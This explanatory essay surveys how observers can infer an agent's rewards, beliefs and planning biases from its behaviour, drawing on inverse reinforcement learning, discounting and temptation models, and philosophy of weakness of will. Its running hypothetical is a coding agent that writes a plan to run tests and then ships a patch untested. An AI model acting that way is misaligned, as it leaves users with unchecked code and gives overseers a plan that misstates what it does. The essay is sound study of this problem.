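When several theories fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this works here. They measure the combined complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

They argue that no planner and reward function that fit the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy with very little extra code. Conversely, it is easy to build such a pair from the policy. One way is to use a planner that always outputs this policy and set the reward to zero. Another is to give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, and use a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be, but they give no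 useful information about what the agent wants.

The true pair can't be much simpler than the alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for people it is more complex, because it has to include detailed information about human biases that the policy doesn't separate out. For example, the amount people will pay for goods shifts when they first see an irrelevant number, and the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. A true account would have to include how much of each price comes from bias. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and thousands of years of work on rationality haven't produced a simple rule for identifying one.

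Armstrong and Mindermann's result depends on how they measure simplicity. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character. They exclude this by requiring a "reasonable" language, one in which short programs can express steps such as negating a reward or finding the highest one. There is no agreed definition of "reasonable", but the requirement seems mild to me, since ordinary languages meet it easily.

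The claim that the true pair of planner and reward is more complex than the useless ones is less secure. It has been argued but not proved, and the evidence for it concerns people. An AI system might consist of a short search procedure and a compact scoring rule, in which case the true pair would be very simple. Even then, simplicity wouldn't single it out, because the planner that ignores its reward could contain the same search procedure and scoring rule, with the official reward set to zero, in a program only slightly longer. We might then learn from the shortest program how the system works, but not which part of it to call the reward.

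The anti-rational agent is even harder to exclude, because its description has only two extra minus signs. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of code. If each minus sign added one bit, the rational explanation would start four times as likely as the anti-rational one, and no later observation would change those odds.

### Adding assumptions or other evidence

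Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation can't supply. For example, an observer might assume that the agent does better than chance at getting what it wants. That rules out the anti-rational coding agent but not the short-sighted one, so the observer would also need to assume something about how far ahead the agent looks.

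People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) relies on this when it proposes training AI systems on a reward learned from users' feedback. It argues that since most people can work out what others intend, a machine should be able to learn to do so from enough labelled examples. This is a sensible basis for a research programme, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. Giving feedback is also behaviour, and a high rating is evidence that the user liked something only if we assume that users rate what they like highly. The assumptions people share about each other may also be less accurate for a coding agent.

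The observer can instead learn the planner from tasks where it already knows the reward. Suppose the coding agent plays a game in which running a check loses one point now but prevents the loss of three points later. If the agent runs the check only 27% of the time, it is probably short-sighted, and the observer can assume the same short-sighted planner when interpreting its real work. According to Skalse and Abate, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the planner and the reward in two separate steps and concluded that this faces significant practical difficulties.

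It also assumes that the agent plans the same way in the game as in its real work, and that it wants the points. The second assumption is doubtful for an AI system, even one trained on the score, as the CoinRun agent showed. Still, the assumption that an agent plans similarly in similar tasks is much easier to check than an assumption about what it wants, because the observer can infer how the agent plans from some games and test whether this predicts its choices in others.

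Evidence from inside the system is more promising in principle, since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies only to observers who see nothing but behaviour. Two systems with the same policy can work differently inside. If researchers found a component that scores the tests and the patch, and changing its scores changed the agent's choice, that would be evidence against the hypothesis that the planner ignores its reward. Finding that the agent's internal computations included next week's bug reports would be evidence against short-sightedness.

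It is hard to know what a system's components mean. The scores that a language model gives to its possible next tokens, for example, are easy to read, but they aren't its rewards. At a temperature of 1, they equal the logarithms of the token probabilities plus a constant. Rawat and Rust point out that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability always fits the observed behaviour perfectly, whatever the true reward is. Calling these scores rewards therefore just restates the policy. A system may also have no separate component that scores options. If it has one, the observer still needs to know whether the rest of the system seeks high scores or avoids them, which an experiment can test.

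### Confusing beliefs with rewards

The coding agent may skip the tests because it doesn't mind bugs, or because it thinks there aren't any. In the usual model of planning, an agent weighs each result by multiplying its probability by its value, so a stronger belief that there are bugs can make up for a weaker concern about them.

Suppose running the tests lowers the agent's utility by 2 units and always catches any bug. If the agent puts the chance of a bug at b and the loss from an uncaught bug at C units, testing is worth bC − 2 more than skipping the tests. If its precision is 1 and it tests 27% of the time, it must value testing at 1 unit less than skipping, so bC = 1. The agent would make the same choices whether it thought that half of all jobs contain a bug and put the loss at 2 units, or thought that one job in a hundred does and put the loss at 100.

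The usual solution is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true odds. If one job in ten contains a bug, the observer concludes that the agent counts a bug as a loss of 10 units. But if the agent thinks that half of all jobs do, this estimate is five times too high. Rawat and Rust note that newer "model-free" methods rely on the same assumption implicitly. These methods learn from the recorded results of actions instead of modelling the odds, so those results stand in for what the agent expected.

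An observer who knows the reward can instead infer the beliefs from the choices. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further restrictions, this let them infer what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. They attribute the players' poor choices to mistaken beliefs. An observer can fairly safely assume that a professional tennis player wants to win, but the coding agent's objective is what the observer is trying to infer.

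The observer can instead try to change the agent's belief. Suppose they show the agent convincing records that half of all jobs in this repository contain a bug. If the agent counts a bug as a loss of 2 units, it will keep testing 27% of the time. If it counts a bug as a loss of 10, it will now test 95% of the time. This only works if the agent takes in the information and acts on it. Asking the agent to estimate the bug rate isn't a sufficient check, since the model in Okcu and colleagues' maze correctly reported walls and then walked into them.

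A third possibility is that the agent has accurate beliefs and cares about bugs but plans badly. Rawat and Rust say there has been relatively little work on telling whether poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from irrational beliefs. The observer could look at the coding agent's other choices that depend on the bug rate, such as how often it warns the user or how much time it sets aside for repairs. If those choices change with the records but its testing doesn't, the agent probably believes the records, and the observer has to explain the skipped tests by the agent's reward function or planner.

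## Explaining reversals over time and under temptation

Suppose a coding agent writes in its plan that it should run the tests first, then ships the patch untested. If it learned in between that the test suite takes two hours, it had a reason to change course. If it learned nothing new, the switch looks like weakness of will, or like two objectives, one guiding the plan and the other guiding the decision to ship. But a single fixed reward function can also produce the switch, depending on how the agent discounts later rewards.

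### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose shipping the patch brings a reward of 6 immediately, and running the tests brings 10 one step later. Under *exponential discounting*, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same number γ. With γ = 0.9, the agent values the patch at 6 and the tests at 9 when it has to choose. Ten steps earlier, it values them at about 2.1 and 3.1. Both values are smaller by the same factor, so the agent prefers the tests at both times.

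The same holds for any two rewards. If a arrives after t steps and b arrives m steps after that, the agent compares γᵗa with γᵗ⁺ᵐb. Dividing both by γᵗ leaves a and γᵐb, which don't depend on t, so the ranking can't change as the options draw nearer. A less patient agent, with γ = 0.5, would choose the patch, by 6 to 5, but it would also have planned to choose it, so impatience alone doesn't explain a broken plan. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that exponential discounting is the only kind that never reverses a ranking as time passes, and credit the proof to work going back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955.

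*Hyperbolic discounting*, which fits experiments on people better, multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), so the first step of delay matters far more than the thirty-first. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, which is less than $100 now, while $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days about $3.23. On the thirtieth day, this person switches to the $100.

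Economists often use a simpler version, *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which adds one extra penalty for anything that isn't immediate:

U = u₀ + b(γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …),

where u₀ is the reward now, u₁ is the reward one step later, and b is a number below 1 that measures the bias towards the present. Laibson (2018), in a lecture on the model, sets b to ½ and γ to 1, so that the agent halves every delayed reward and otherwise doesn't mind waiting.

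With these numbers, the coding agent breaks its plan. The rewards themselves stay at 6 for the patch and 10 for the tests. When the agent plans ahead, both rewards are delayed, so it values the patch at 3 and the tests at 5. At the moment of choice, only the reward for the tests is delayed, so the agent values the patch at 6 and the tests at 5, and it chooses the patch.

The choice need not be akratic, though it looks that way. If the agent's judgement follows its discounted values, the agent changed its mind before it acted and then did what it judged best. Behavioural economists still call this impulsiveness, which *"Eyes Open" Self Control* describes as temporarily preferring an option that is poorer by one's usual standards, without new information about its value. The psychiatrist George Ainslie developed this idea into an account of weak will.

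Such reversals can mislead an observer who ignores timing. If the agent's precision is 1, it picks the tests 88% of the time when choosing well in advance and 27% of the time at the moment of choice. An observer who pools equal numbers of both would see it pick the tests about 58% of the time and conclude that it hardly cares which option it gets.

### What the agent would pay to commit itself

Two agents with the same bias towards the present can differ in whether they foresee their own reversals. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) distinguishes *naive* agents, which expect their future preferences to match their present ones, from *sophisticated* agents, which predict their future preferences correctly.

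Suppose that one step before the choice, the coding agent can turn on a setting that blocks untested code. A sophisticated agent expects to ship the patch if the setting is off. At this point, it values shipping the patch at 3 and running the tests at 5, so it would give up as much as 2 units of value immediately to turn on the setting. If it could give up the value later instead, it would agree to give up as much as 4, because it also halves delayed losses. A naive agent expects to run the tests anyway, so it gives up nothing for the setting and then ships the patch. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson drew the same conclusion about savers. People who discount hyperbolically have a motive to restrict their own future choices, for example by holding assets that they can't sell quickly.

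If an agent gives something up to restrict its own later choices, that is good evidence that it foresees a reversal, but a refusal to do so is ambiguous. A naive agent, which doesn't foresee that it will switch from the tests to the patch, refuses and ships the patch, and so does an agent that has always preferred the patch. The observer can tell them apart by requiring a binding choice in advance, because the naive agent will pick the tests and the other will pick the patch. The choice has to bind, since a plan that the agent can ignore later is only a stated preference.

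O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a naive agent's choices can also reveal its naivety when nobody offers it a commitment. Suppose the coding agent must repair a configuration file in one of four sessions, and the repair takes 4 units of effort in the first session, then 5, 7 and 9. The agent gives future effort half the weight of present effort. If it is naive, it compares 4 now with 2.5 next session and puts the repair off. It does the same in the second session, comparing 5 with 3.5, and in the third, comparing 7 with 4.5. It therefore does the repair in the last session, when it takes 9 units of effort.

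A sophisticated agent works backwards. It knows that it would put the job off in the third session, and also in the second, when it would compare 5 now with half of the 9 it would face in the last session. In the first session it therefore compares 4 now with half of that same 9, which is 4.5, and does the repair immediately. An unbiased agent would do the same. The observer can therefore detect the naive agent's bias from its behaviour but not the sophisticated agent's, although the bias is equally strong in both.

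### Inferring preferences along with the bias

Evans and colleagues built these planners into Bayesian IRL. Their method uses an agent's path through a small simulated town to calculate how probable each combination of values, beliefs, discount rate, choice noise and planner type (unbiased, naive or sophisticated) is.

In one example, Alice sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. An identical shop was closer to where she started, so her route is a poor one for either goal. The model infers that she either chooses very noisily or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut, because she set off for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

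If the town also has a noodle shop that has closed, Beth's route has another possible explanation. She may have been heading there without knowing it was closed, then settled for the café. The observer can't tell from one walk which explanation is right, so the model gives both some probability.

In the most useful example, an agent takes three walks, two ending at a donut shop and one at a café. A model that allows for time inconsistency still assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A model that assumes the agent is time-consistent infers that it prefers donuts and has to treat the café visit as noise.

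Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people saw evidence of a preference for the café and then rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's route. They rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. In the second, 31 people explained Alice's route in their own words and 40 explained Beth's, without having seen any history. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than time inconsistency. The three most plausible explanations were the same for the model and for these people. In the third, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% inferred a preference for the café, with a margin of error of 7 points.

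That margin includes an even split, so the last result is weak support for the model. The share of people who reach a conclusion is also a different quantity from one model's confidence in it. Still, if everyone had inferred that the agent preferred whatever it chose most often, a clear majority would have picked the donut. The larger problem is that a model can agree with people and still be wrong, and Evans and colleagues themselves call for another standard. People know from experience that donuts are tempting, but they have no comparable experience of what it is like to be a coding agent near a quick patch, if it is like anything.

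### What remains unknown when the bias is known

Skalse and Abate ask which reward functions are still possible when the observer knows exactly how the agent discounts and whether it is naive or sophisticated. They add a third kind of agent, a *resolute* one, which keeps to its initial ranking even after its preferences have changed.

The paper's example is a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step after that is 30. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the plan looks worthwhile. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. A resolute agent joins and exercises, a naive one joins and goes home, and a sophisticated one never joins. All three have the same reward function and the same discounting,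 so knowing that an agent discounts hyperbolically isn't enough to determine how it plans.

For naive and sophisticated agents that choose noisily by the Boltzmann formula, Skalse and Abate prove that the policy determines the reward function up to a version of potential shaping adapted to the agent's discounting. The remaining ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of the same agent in the same environment, but observers often want to know what the agent would do without its bias, for example to help it, and for that the ambiguity matters. In nearly every environment where all jobs eventually end, for every possible reward function there is another that produces exactly the same biased behaviour but makes different behaviour optimal under exponential discounting. This result covers all three kinds of agent and applies whenever the agent discounts the first step of delay differently from the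 exponential standard.

The coding agent's final choice shows why. The agent compares 6 for the patch with half of 10 for the tests. A second agent that got nothing for the results of the tests, but 5 at once for starting them, would make the same comparison. Without the halving, the first agent would run the tests, by 10 to 6, and the second would ship the patch, by 6 to 5. An observer could separate these two reward functions by offering a commitment in advance, because the second agent would prefer the patch even then, by 3 to 2.5. But by the theorem, there would still be another pair of reward functions that the observer couldn't separate.

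Observers can at least measure the discounting separately. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) assumes that the observer knows the reward and looks for moments when a person switches from one action to another. The two actions should be worth the same at those moments, so the method picks the discount function that brings their Q-values closest together. Suppose the coding agent plays a game for points, and switches from waiting for 10 points to taking 6 immediately once the delay reaches four steps. Then 10/(1 + 4k) = 6, so k is 1/6. This method has the same weaknesses as learning any other part of the planner from a game, and the theorem still applies because it already assumes that the observer knows the discounting.

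### Temptation without a change of preference

An agent might resist the patch every time and still be better off if nobody had offered it. Discounting alone doesn't explain that, because a sophisticated discounter only pays to remove options that it would otherwise choose. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model it by looking at how an agent ranks menus before it has to choose from them. They give a menu A the value

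U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

Here u is the *commitment utility*, the value of an option when it is the only one on the menu, and v is the *temptation utility*. The agent chooses the option with the highest u + v. Self-control lowers its utility by the gap in v between the most tempting option and the one it chooses.

Suppose the tests have a commitment utility of 5 and a temptation utility of 0, and the patch has 2 and 2. When both are on the menu, the tests score 5 + 0 and the patch scores 2 + 2, so the agent runs the tests. The menu is worth only 5 − 2 = 3, because the highest temptation utility on it is subtracted. A menu with only the patch is worth 2, and one with only the tests is worth 5, so the agent would give up as much as 2 units to have the patch removed, even though it would not ship the patch if it stayed on the menu.

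If the patch's temptation utility were 4 instead, the patch would score 6, the agent would ship it, and the menu would be worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as having only the patch. Gul and Pesendorfer also consider an agent for which temptation is always too strong to resist. This agent behaves exactly like Strotz's, whose preferences change between planning and acting, so an observer can't tell a change of preference from an overwhelming temptation.

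Although the model uses two functions, it assigns each menu one number, so the ranking of menus is complete and transitive. The agent's preferences don't change between planning and choosing. If the agent sometimes resists temptation, u and v can only be rescaled together, so they share a unit and it makes sense to subtract a temptation of 2 from a commitment utility of 5. The final choices also fit a single function, because the agent always maximises u + v. An observer who sees only those choices will fit values of 5 for the tests and 4 for the patch, find no inconsistency, and miss the temptation.

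The model's main testable assumption is *set betweenness*, meaning that if an agent likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. This fails if two tempting shortcuts together are harder to resist than either alone. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that the assumption excludes plausible kinds of temptation, and they propose weaker assumptions. In *Uphill self-control*, Noor and Takeoka (2010) keep set betweenness but make each further unit of temptation harder to resist than the last.

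With a language model, the observer also has to rule out more ordinary reasons for preferring a short menu. The coding agent may perform better when its instructions list fewer tools, or it may have learned from its training text that removing temptations is prudent. If it gives up as much to remove an equally long but useless option as it does to remove the patch, temptation isn't the explanation.

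### Two rewards with different discount rates

Gul and Pesendorfer's model has only two periods. To handle longer sequences of actions, Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gives an agent a reward r₁ for an automatic system and a reward r₂ for a reflective one, with r₁ discounted more steeply. For a single immediate choice, the agent maximises

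r₂(a) − ψ[r₁(a*) − r₁(a)],

where a* is the action with the highest r₁ and ψ is the cost of overriding it. Replacing r₂ with u and ψr₁ with v gives Gul and Pesendorfer's formula.

Suppose a donut has an r₁ of 1 and an r₂ of −1, while a kale smoothie has an r₁ of 0 and an r₂ of 1. With ψ = 3, the donut is worth −1 and the kale is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent eats the donut. When it chooses for tomorrow, with discount factors of 0.6 for r₁ and 0.99 for r₂, the kale is worth 0.99 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.81 and the donut is worth −0.99, so it commits to the kale. The agent's plan reverses even though both rewards are discounted exponentially.

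Peysakhovich then simulated such agents on a grid containing one donut and one smoothie. They often walked around the donut to reach the smoothie, but ate the donut if they started close to it. Standard IRL, given the correct discount rates and plenty of data, inferred that the agents liked donuts. An assistant relying on that result would serve donuts to agents that were trying to avoid them. Dual-system IRL fits both rewards, and only the fitted r₁ favoured the donut.

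The result depended on which version of the model was used. In one version, the agent's control cost depends on what it will actually do later, and in the other, on the assumption that it will give in later. Fitting the second version to an agent of the first kind gave the same wrong answer as standard IRL, but fitting the first version to an agent of the second kind still got the order of preferences right. Calling the answer "wrong" assumes that r₂ represents what the agent truly wants. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and it is easier to accept for a dieter than for a coding agent.

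Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, leaves out the control cost and simply adds a long-run reward L to a short-run reward S:

value at time t = Σ [γ_Lⁿ L(t + n) + γ_Sⁿ S(t + n)],

where the sum runs over delays n = 0, 1, 2, … and γ_S is smaller than γ_L. Suppose the patch brings 6 units of S at once and the tests bring 6 units of L a step later, with γ_S = 0.5 and γ_L = 0.9. The patch wins at the moment of choice, by 6 to 5.4, but the tests win one step earlier, by 4.86 to 3.

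Armstrong considers how to turn such an agent into a consistent one, and finds a drawback in each obvious method. Freezing the agent's current weights nearly eliminates S, because after ten steps L counts about 357 times as much relative to S as it did at the start. Giving both rewards the same discount rate makes S count for far too much in long-term plans. A third option is a new reward that reproduces roughly the agent's usual mix of the two. Vanessa Kosoy replied that freezing is correct by definition, since an agent designing its successor now would give it the values it has now. But the same agent would freeze different weights one step later, when a nearby patch counts for more, so her argument doesn't establish which moment's weights to use.

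### Changing weights or two objectives?

In Armstrong's model, the agent maximises a single weighted sum at any moment, and only the weights change as the options draw nearer. To test whether changing weights can explain the coding agent's choices, the observer should offer it all three pairs many times each in fresh sessions, with the same information, the same time left and the same delay before each reward. The observer should then repeat the whole set with different delays.

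If the weights change, each set of choices should fit one ranking plus noise, and the ranking should differ from set to set in a regular way. If the agent instead draws one of several rankings at random for each choice, the conflict will appear within each set. The earlier agent with three equally likely rankings, for example, would show the same two-to-one cycle at every delay.

The observer should also vary the delay before a reward separately from the time left in the session. An agent biased towards the present ships the patch whenever its reward is immediate, even at the start of a session, whereas an agent that cares more about speed near a deadline ships it late in the session, even if every reward is a step away.

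The observer can distinguish a single biased discount function from two rewards with different discount rates by offering two options that bring the same kind of reward. Suppose one option saves the user 6 minutes and the other saves 10 minutes one step later. An agent that halves the value of anything delayed, however long the delay, will pick the 10 minutes in advance and the 6 when the time comes. If saving time counts only towards a short-run reward with a discount factor of 0.5 per step, the agent will pick the 6 minutes both times, by 3 to 2.5 in advance and by 6 to 5 when the time comes. An agent that reverses between tests and patches, but never between two ways of saving time, probably has two rewards. A reversal between two ways of saving time is less conclusive, because saving time may count towards both rewards, and Peysakhovich notes that two systems together can produce discounting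 that looks hyperbolic.

Finally, the observer can let the agent pay to remove options before it chooses. If the agent pays to remove an option that it would reliably have turned down, this suggests that temptation makes it worse off even when it resists. Neither present bias nor Armstrong's model predicts such a payment.

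## What philosophers mean by weakness of will

In the models of discounting and temptation, the coding agent ships the patch because doing so scores highest by its own measure when it chooses. Philosophers have mostly asked about a stranger case, in which the agent ships the patch freely and on purpose while still judging that running the tests would be better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains that nobody is puzzled when someone chooses the more expensive of two holidays, since she may think it better overall. If she thinks it worse overall and books it anyway, we start to doubt that she really thinks so, or that she was free to choose. Judgements about what is best overall seem to be connected to action in a way that judgements about price are not. Accounts of weak will differ mainly in how close they take this connection to be. The difference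 matters when an agent's plan favours the tests but its log shows a patch, and an observer must decide which is better evidence of the agent's objective.

### Denying that it happens

In Plato's *Protagoras* (1924 translation), Socrates attacks the popular idea that people who act badly often know what is best but are "overcome by pleasure". He first argues that people who say this judge good and bad only by pleasure and pain. They call some pleasures bad only because these lead to disease and poverty, and they call painful medical treatment good because it leads to health. But if pleasure is the same as good, their explanation is that someone did a bad thing, knowing it was bad, because something good overcame him. Socrates says this makes sense only if the person accepted a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good. He argues that nobody who weighed both correctly would do that, so the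 person must have weighed them wrongly.

Socrates thinks that pleasures and pains, like objects, look bigger when they are near, and that this leads people to choose badly. An "art of measurement" would correct the error, so he concludes that what people call being overcome by pleasure is really ignorance.

The coding agent from the last section valued the patch at 6 and the tests at 10, but counted the tests as only 5 because their benefit came later. Economists treat that halving as a fact about how the agent discounts. Socrates would treat it as a mistake and expect the agent to run the tests once someone showed it the true sizes of the benefits at the moment of choice. His argument requires that speed and correctness be measured on a single scale. If they have no common unit, an agent that gives up one for the other hasn't necessarily measured anything wrongly. The philosopher Julia Haas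 argues in *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will* (2018) that Socrates doesn't deny that people have the everyday experience of weakness of will, and rejects only the popular explanation of it.

R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He argued that value judgements exist to guide conduct, so "I ought to run the tests" must answer the question "What shall I do?" Answering that question takes a command to oneself, such as "Let me run the tests", rather than a description of the world. On his view, anyone who sincerely accepts the judgement therefore accepts the command, and sincerely accepting a command to oneself means carrying it out if one can. So if the coding agent shipped the patch without running the tests when it could have run them, it didn't really judge that it ought to run them.

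Hare allows two explanations of apparent weakness of will. The agent may have been unable to do what it judged best, as he thought Medea was when her passions overcame her. Or it may have used "ought" in what he calls an inverted-commas sense, meaning only that most people would say it ought to act that way. The second explanation is a serious possibility for a language model, which learned the word from human writing. When a model writes that the tests should come first, it may only be reporting what software engineers usually recommend.

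These explanations don't seem to cover every case. The philosopher J. L. Austin imagined taking two portions of an ice-cream dessert that had been divided into one portion for each person at the table. He imagined doing this without snatching or losing control, and wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse."

Hare in effect makes revealed preference true by definition, since whatever an agent does when free to do otherwise shows what it judged best. No record of the agent's judgements and acts could count against this. He thought the alternative was worse, because if value judgements had no necessary connection to action, choosing what one thinks worst would need no more explanation than judging a stone the roundest in the area and leaving it on the ground. Most later philosophers have looked for a connection that allows weakness of will but still explains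 why it seems strange.

### Davidson's two judgements

Donald Davidson set out the problem in 1970 as a conflict between two plausible principles and an obvious fact. The principles are:

- P1: If an agent wants to do *a* more than *b* and believes itself free to do either, then it will intentionally do *a* if it does either intentionally.
- P2: If an agent judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, then it wants to do *a* more than *b*.

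Together, these principles imply that an agent never intentionally ships the patch if it judges running the tests to be better and thinks it could run them. Davidson thought the principles were roughly right, but he was also certain that people act against their better judgement.

Davidson resolved the conflict by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. While the coding agent deliberates, it makes *conditional* judgements, such as "given that the patch is quicker, the patch is better" and "given that bugs are costly, the tests are better". It can then weigh everything it thinks relevant and judge that, all things considered, the tests are better. He argued that even this judgement is conditional, because it states what a body of reasons supports. A detective can likewise think that all the evidence so far points to one suspect without concluding that the suspect did it. The *unconditional*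 judgement is simply that the tests are better. P2 applies only to unconditional judgements, so an agent can judge the tests better all things considered, never draw the unconditional conclusion, and ship the patch without violating either principle.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the agent does reach an unconditional judgement in favour of the patch, but it bases that judgement on only some of its reasons. It considers the patch's speed and ignores the harm bugs could cause. It hasn't contradicted itself, but it has broken what Davidson calls the *principle of continence*, which requires an agent to perform the action it judges best on all the available relevant reasons. It has a reason to ship the patch but, by its own standards, no adequate reason to ship it rather than run the tests.

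Many philosophers think this leaves out the central case. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Davidson would have to say that Sam never quite concluded that abstaining was better, but nothing in the story suggests this. The distinction is also hard to apply to a language model, because its choice between writing "the tests are better" and "all things considered, the tests are better" might not mean much.

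As Haas notes, Davidson later called his 1970 analysis more descriptive than explanatory. In 1982 he suggested explaining such cases by supposing that the mind has two semi-autonomous parts, one that judges a course of action best and another that prompts a different one, each with its own supporting beliefs and desires.

### Weakness or compulsion?

In 1977 Gary Watson questioned whether someone like Sam drinks freely if he really does judge it best to abstain. Watson asked why such a drinker doesn't resist. If the drinker decides that resisting isn't worth the effort, his judgement has changed. If he underestimates the effort he needs, he has made a mistake about himself, which is a different fault from weakness. Watson concluded that the drinker must have been unable to resist. On his view, weak and compulsive people both act on desires they can't resist, but a person with normal self-control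 could have resisted the weak person's desire.

Alfred Mele replied that the strongest desire at a given moment need not be irresistible. The drinker might have thought about the next morning or left the room, and either could have changed which desire was strongest. She may have lacked the motivation to try, rather than the ability. Mele also rejects the link between judgement and motivation in P2. In *Irrationality* (1987) he argues that the strength of a desire can fail to match how good we think its object is, for example because a reward seems close. Critics such as Sarah Buss and Sergio Tenenbaum answer that this brings back the original worry, because an act hardly looks free if the agent is horrified by it and a badly disproportionate desire still causes it.

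In The Brains Blog's roundtable *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, Chandra Sripada tries to distinguish weakness of will from compulsion. He argues that people have a faculty of will, separate from both judgement and appetite, which can restrain appetite but doesn't have to. On his account, appetite overpowers the will in compulsion, while in weakness the will could restrain appetite but doesn't.

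Incentives offer some evidence of which is happening. In the same roundtable, Neil Levy describes Nessa, who judges that she ought to work on a paper and watches Netflix instead. She would have worked if someone had paid her, so her behaviour responds to reasons. Similarly, if the coding agent runs the tests whenever a failed patch would block a release, it is able to run them. But this doesn't fully answer Watson, because an agent that resists when the stakes are high may still be unable to resist when they are low. Watson suggested in 1975 that compulsion can also be identified by motive, because compulsive agents act to get rid of a desire, whereas people normally act to satisfy one.

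### Broken resolutions and changed minds

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that what people ordinarily call weakness of will is giving up a *resolution* too readily, and that philosophers had been discussing something else. A resolution is an intention that someone forms to resist inclinations they expect to have later. Suppose I resolve on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday because I expect to feel lazy. If I then stay at home because I feel lazy, my will was weak, but it wasn't if I stay at home because I have broken my leg. The difference is whether it was reasonable to give up the resolution, so we can't identify weakness of will from a log of plans and acts alone.

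This applies to few of the plans an AI system abandons. If a coding agent lists "run tests" as step one and then skips it, it has dropped an intention, but not necessarily a resolution. A better candidate would be an agent that writes a note to run the tests even if the patch looks obviously right, then ships the patch untested because it looks obviously right.

On Holton's account, an agent can be weak-willed without being akratic, because it may change its judgement along with its plan. Alison McIntyre points out that if only akrasia counts as irrational, people have a perverse incentive to talk themselves into thinking that giving in is best. She thinks that people who give in usually do better to admit that they shouldn't.

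Levy thinks such changes of judgement explain at least some cases of weak will, including some that look akratic. He argued in 2011 that people give in when they run out of a limited resource for self-control, but he lost confidence in that account after crucial experiments failed to replicate. He now proposes *judgement shift*, a term he takes from Holton. He took inspiration from research on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that responds to unexpected rewards and to unexpected signs that a reward is coming. Such a sign conflicts with a person's expectation that they won't have the reward now. They can remove the conflict by acting, or by changing the expectation and deciding that they should have the reward after all, perhaps because the day has been especially trying. Levy calls the extension of this account from addiction to everyday weakness of will "doubly speculative".

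He also doubts that any single explanation covers every case, or that people can reliably tell by introspection which one applies to them. He suspects that people are often wrong about their own best judgement, and report what they ought to do by some moral or prudential standard as if it were their overall view.

George Ainslie also describes a ranking that changes, but he explains how an agent can resist the change. To counter the reversals that hyperbolic discounting causes, people can bargain with their future selves by treating each choice as a prediction of the next ones. Suppose the coding agent will face the same choice again later. If it considers only today's choice, shipping the patch is worth 6 and running the tests is worth 5. But if it expects to repeat today's choice next time, it also counts the later patch as 3 or the later tests as 5. Shipping both times is then worth 9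 and testing both times is worth 10, so the agent runs the tests today, although it hasn't become any more patient. This stops working if the agent can treat today as an exception, because the comparison is then 6 against 5 again.

Discounting leaves some cases unexplained. In the roundtable, Nora Heinzelmann describes a diner who orders dessert while telling her friends that she really prefers a good night's sleep. The model equates preference with choice, so it implies that either the order or the remark isn't genuine. Heinzelmann also discusses children who can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. Some start to wait and then give up, although the second marshmallow is closer than when they started. Simple discounting predicts that waiting gets more attractive, so explaining why they give up takes a more complex model, such as one that includes uncertainty or visceral impulses.

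### Several systems for choosing

Haas replaces the philosophers' notion of desire with reward and value, in the reinforcement-learning sense used earlier. She argues that people estimate value with at least three systems. A *hardwired* system approaches attractive things and withdraws from unpleasant ones. A *habitual* system stores how well actions have turned out before. A *deliberative* system works through the possible consequences. Each system also estimates its likely accuracy in the present situation, and the one with the highest estimate takes control. Because control depends on expected accuracy rather than value, a person can judge by deliberation that one option is better and still take the other.

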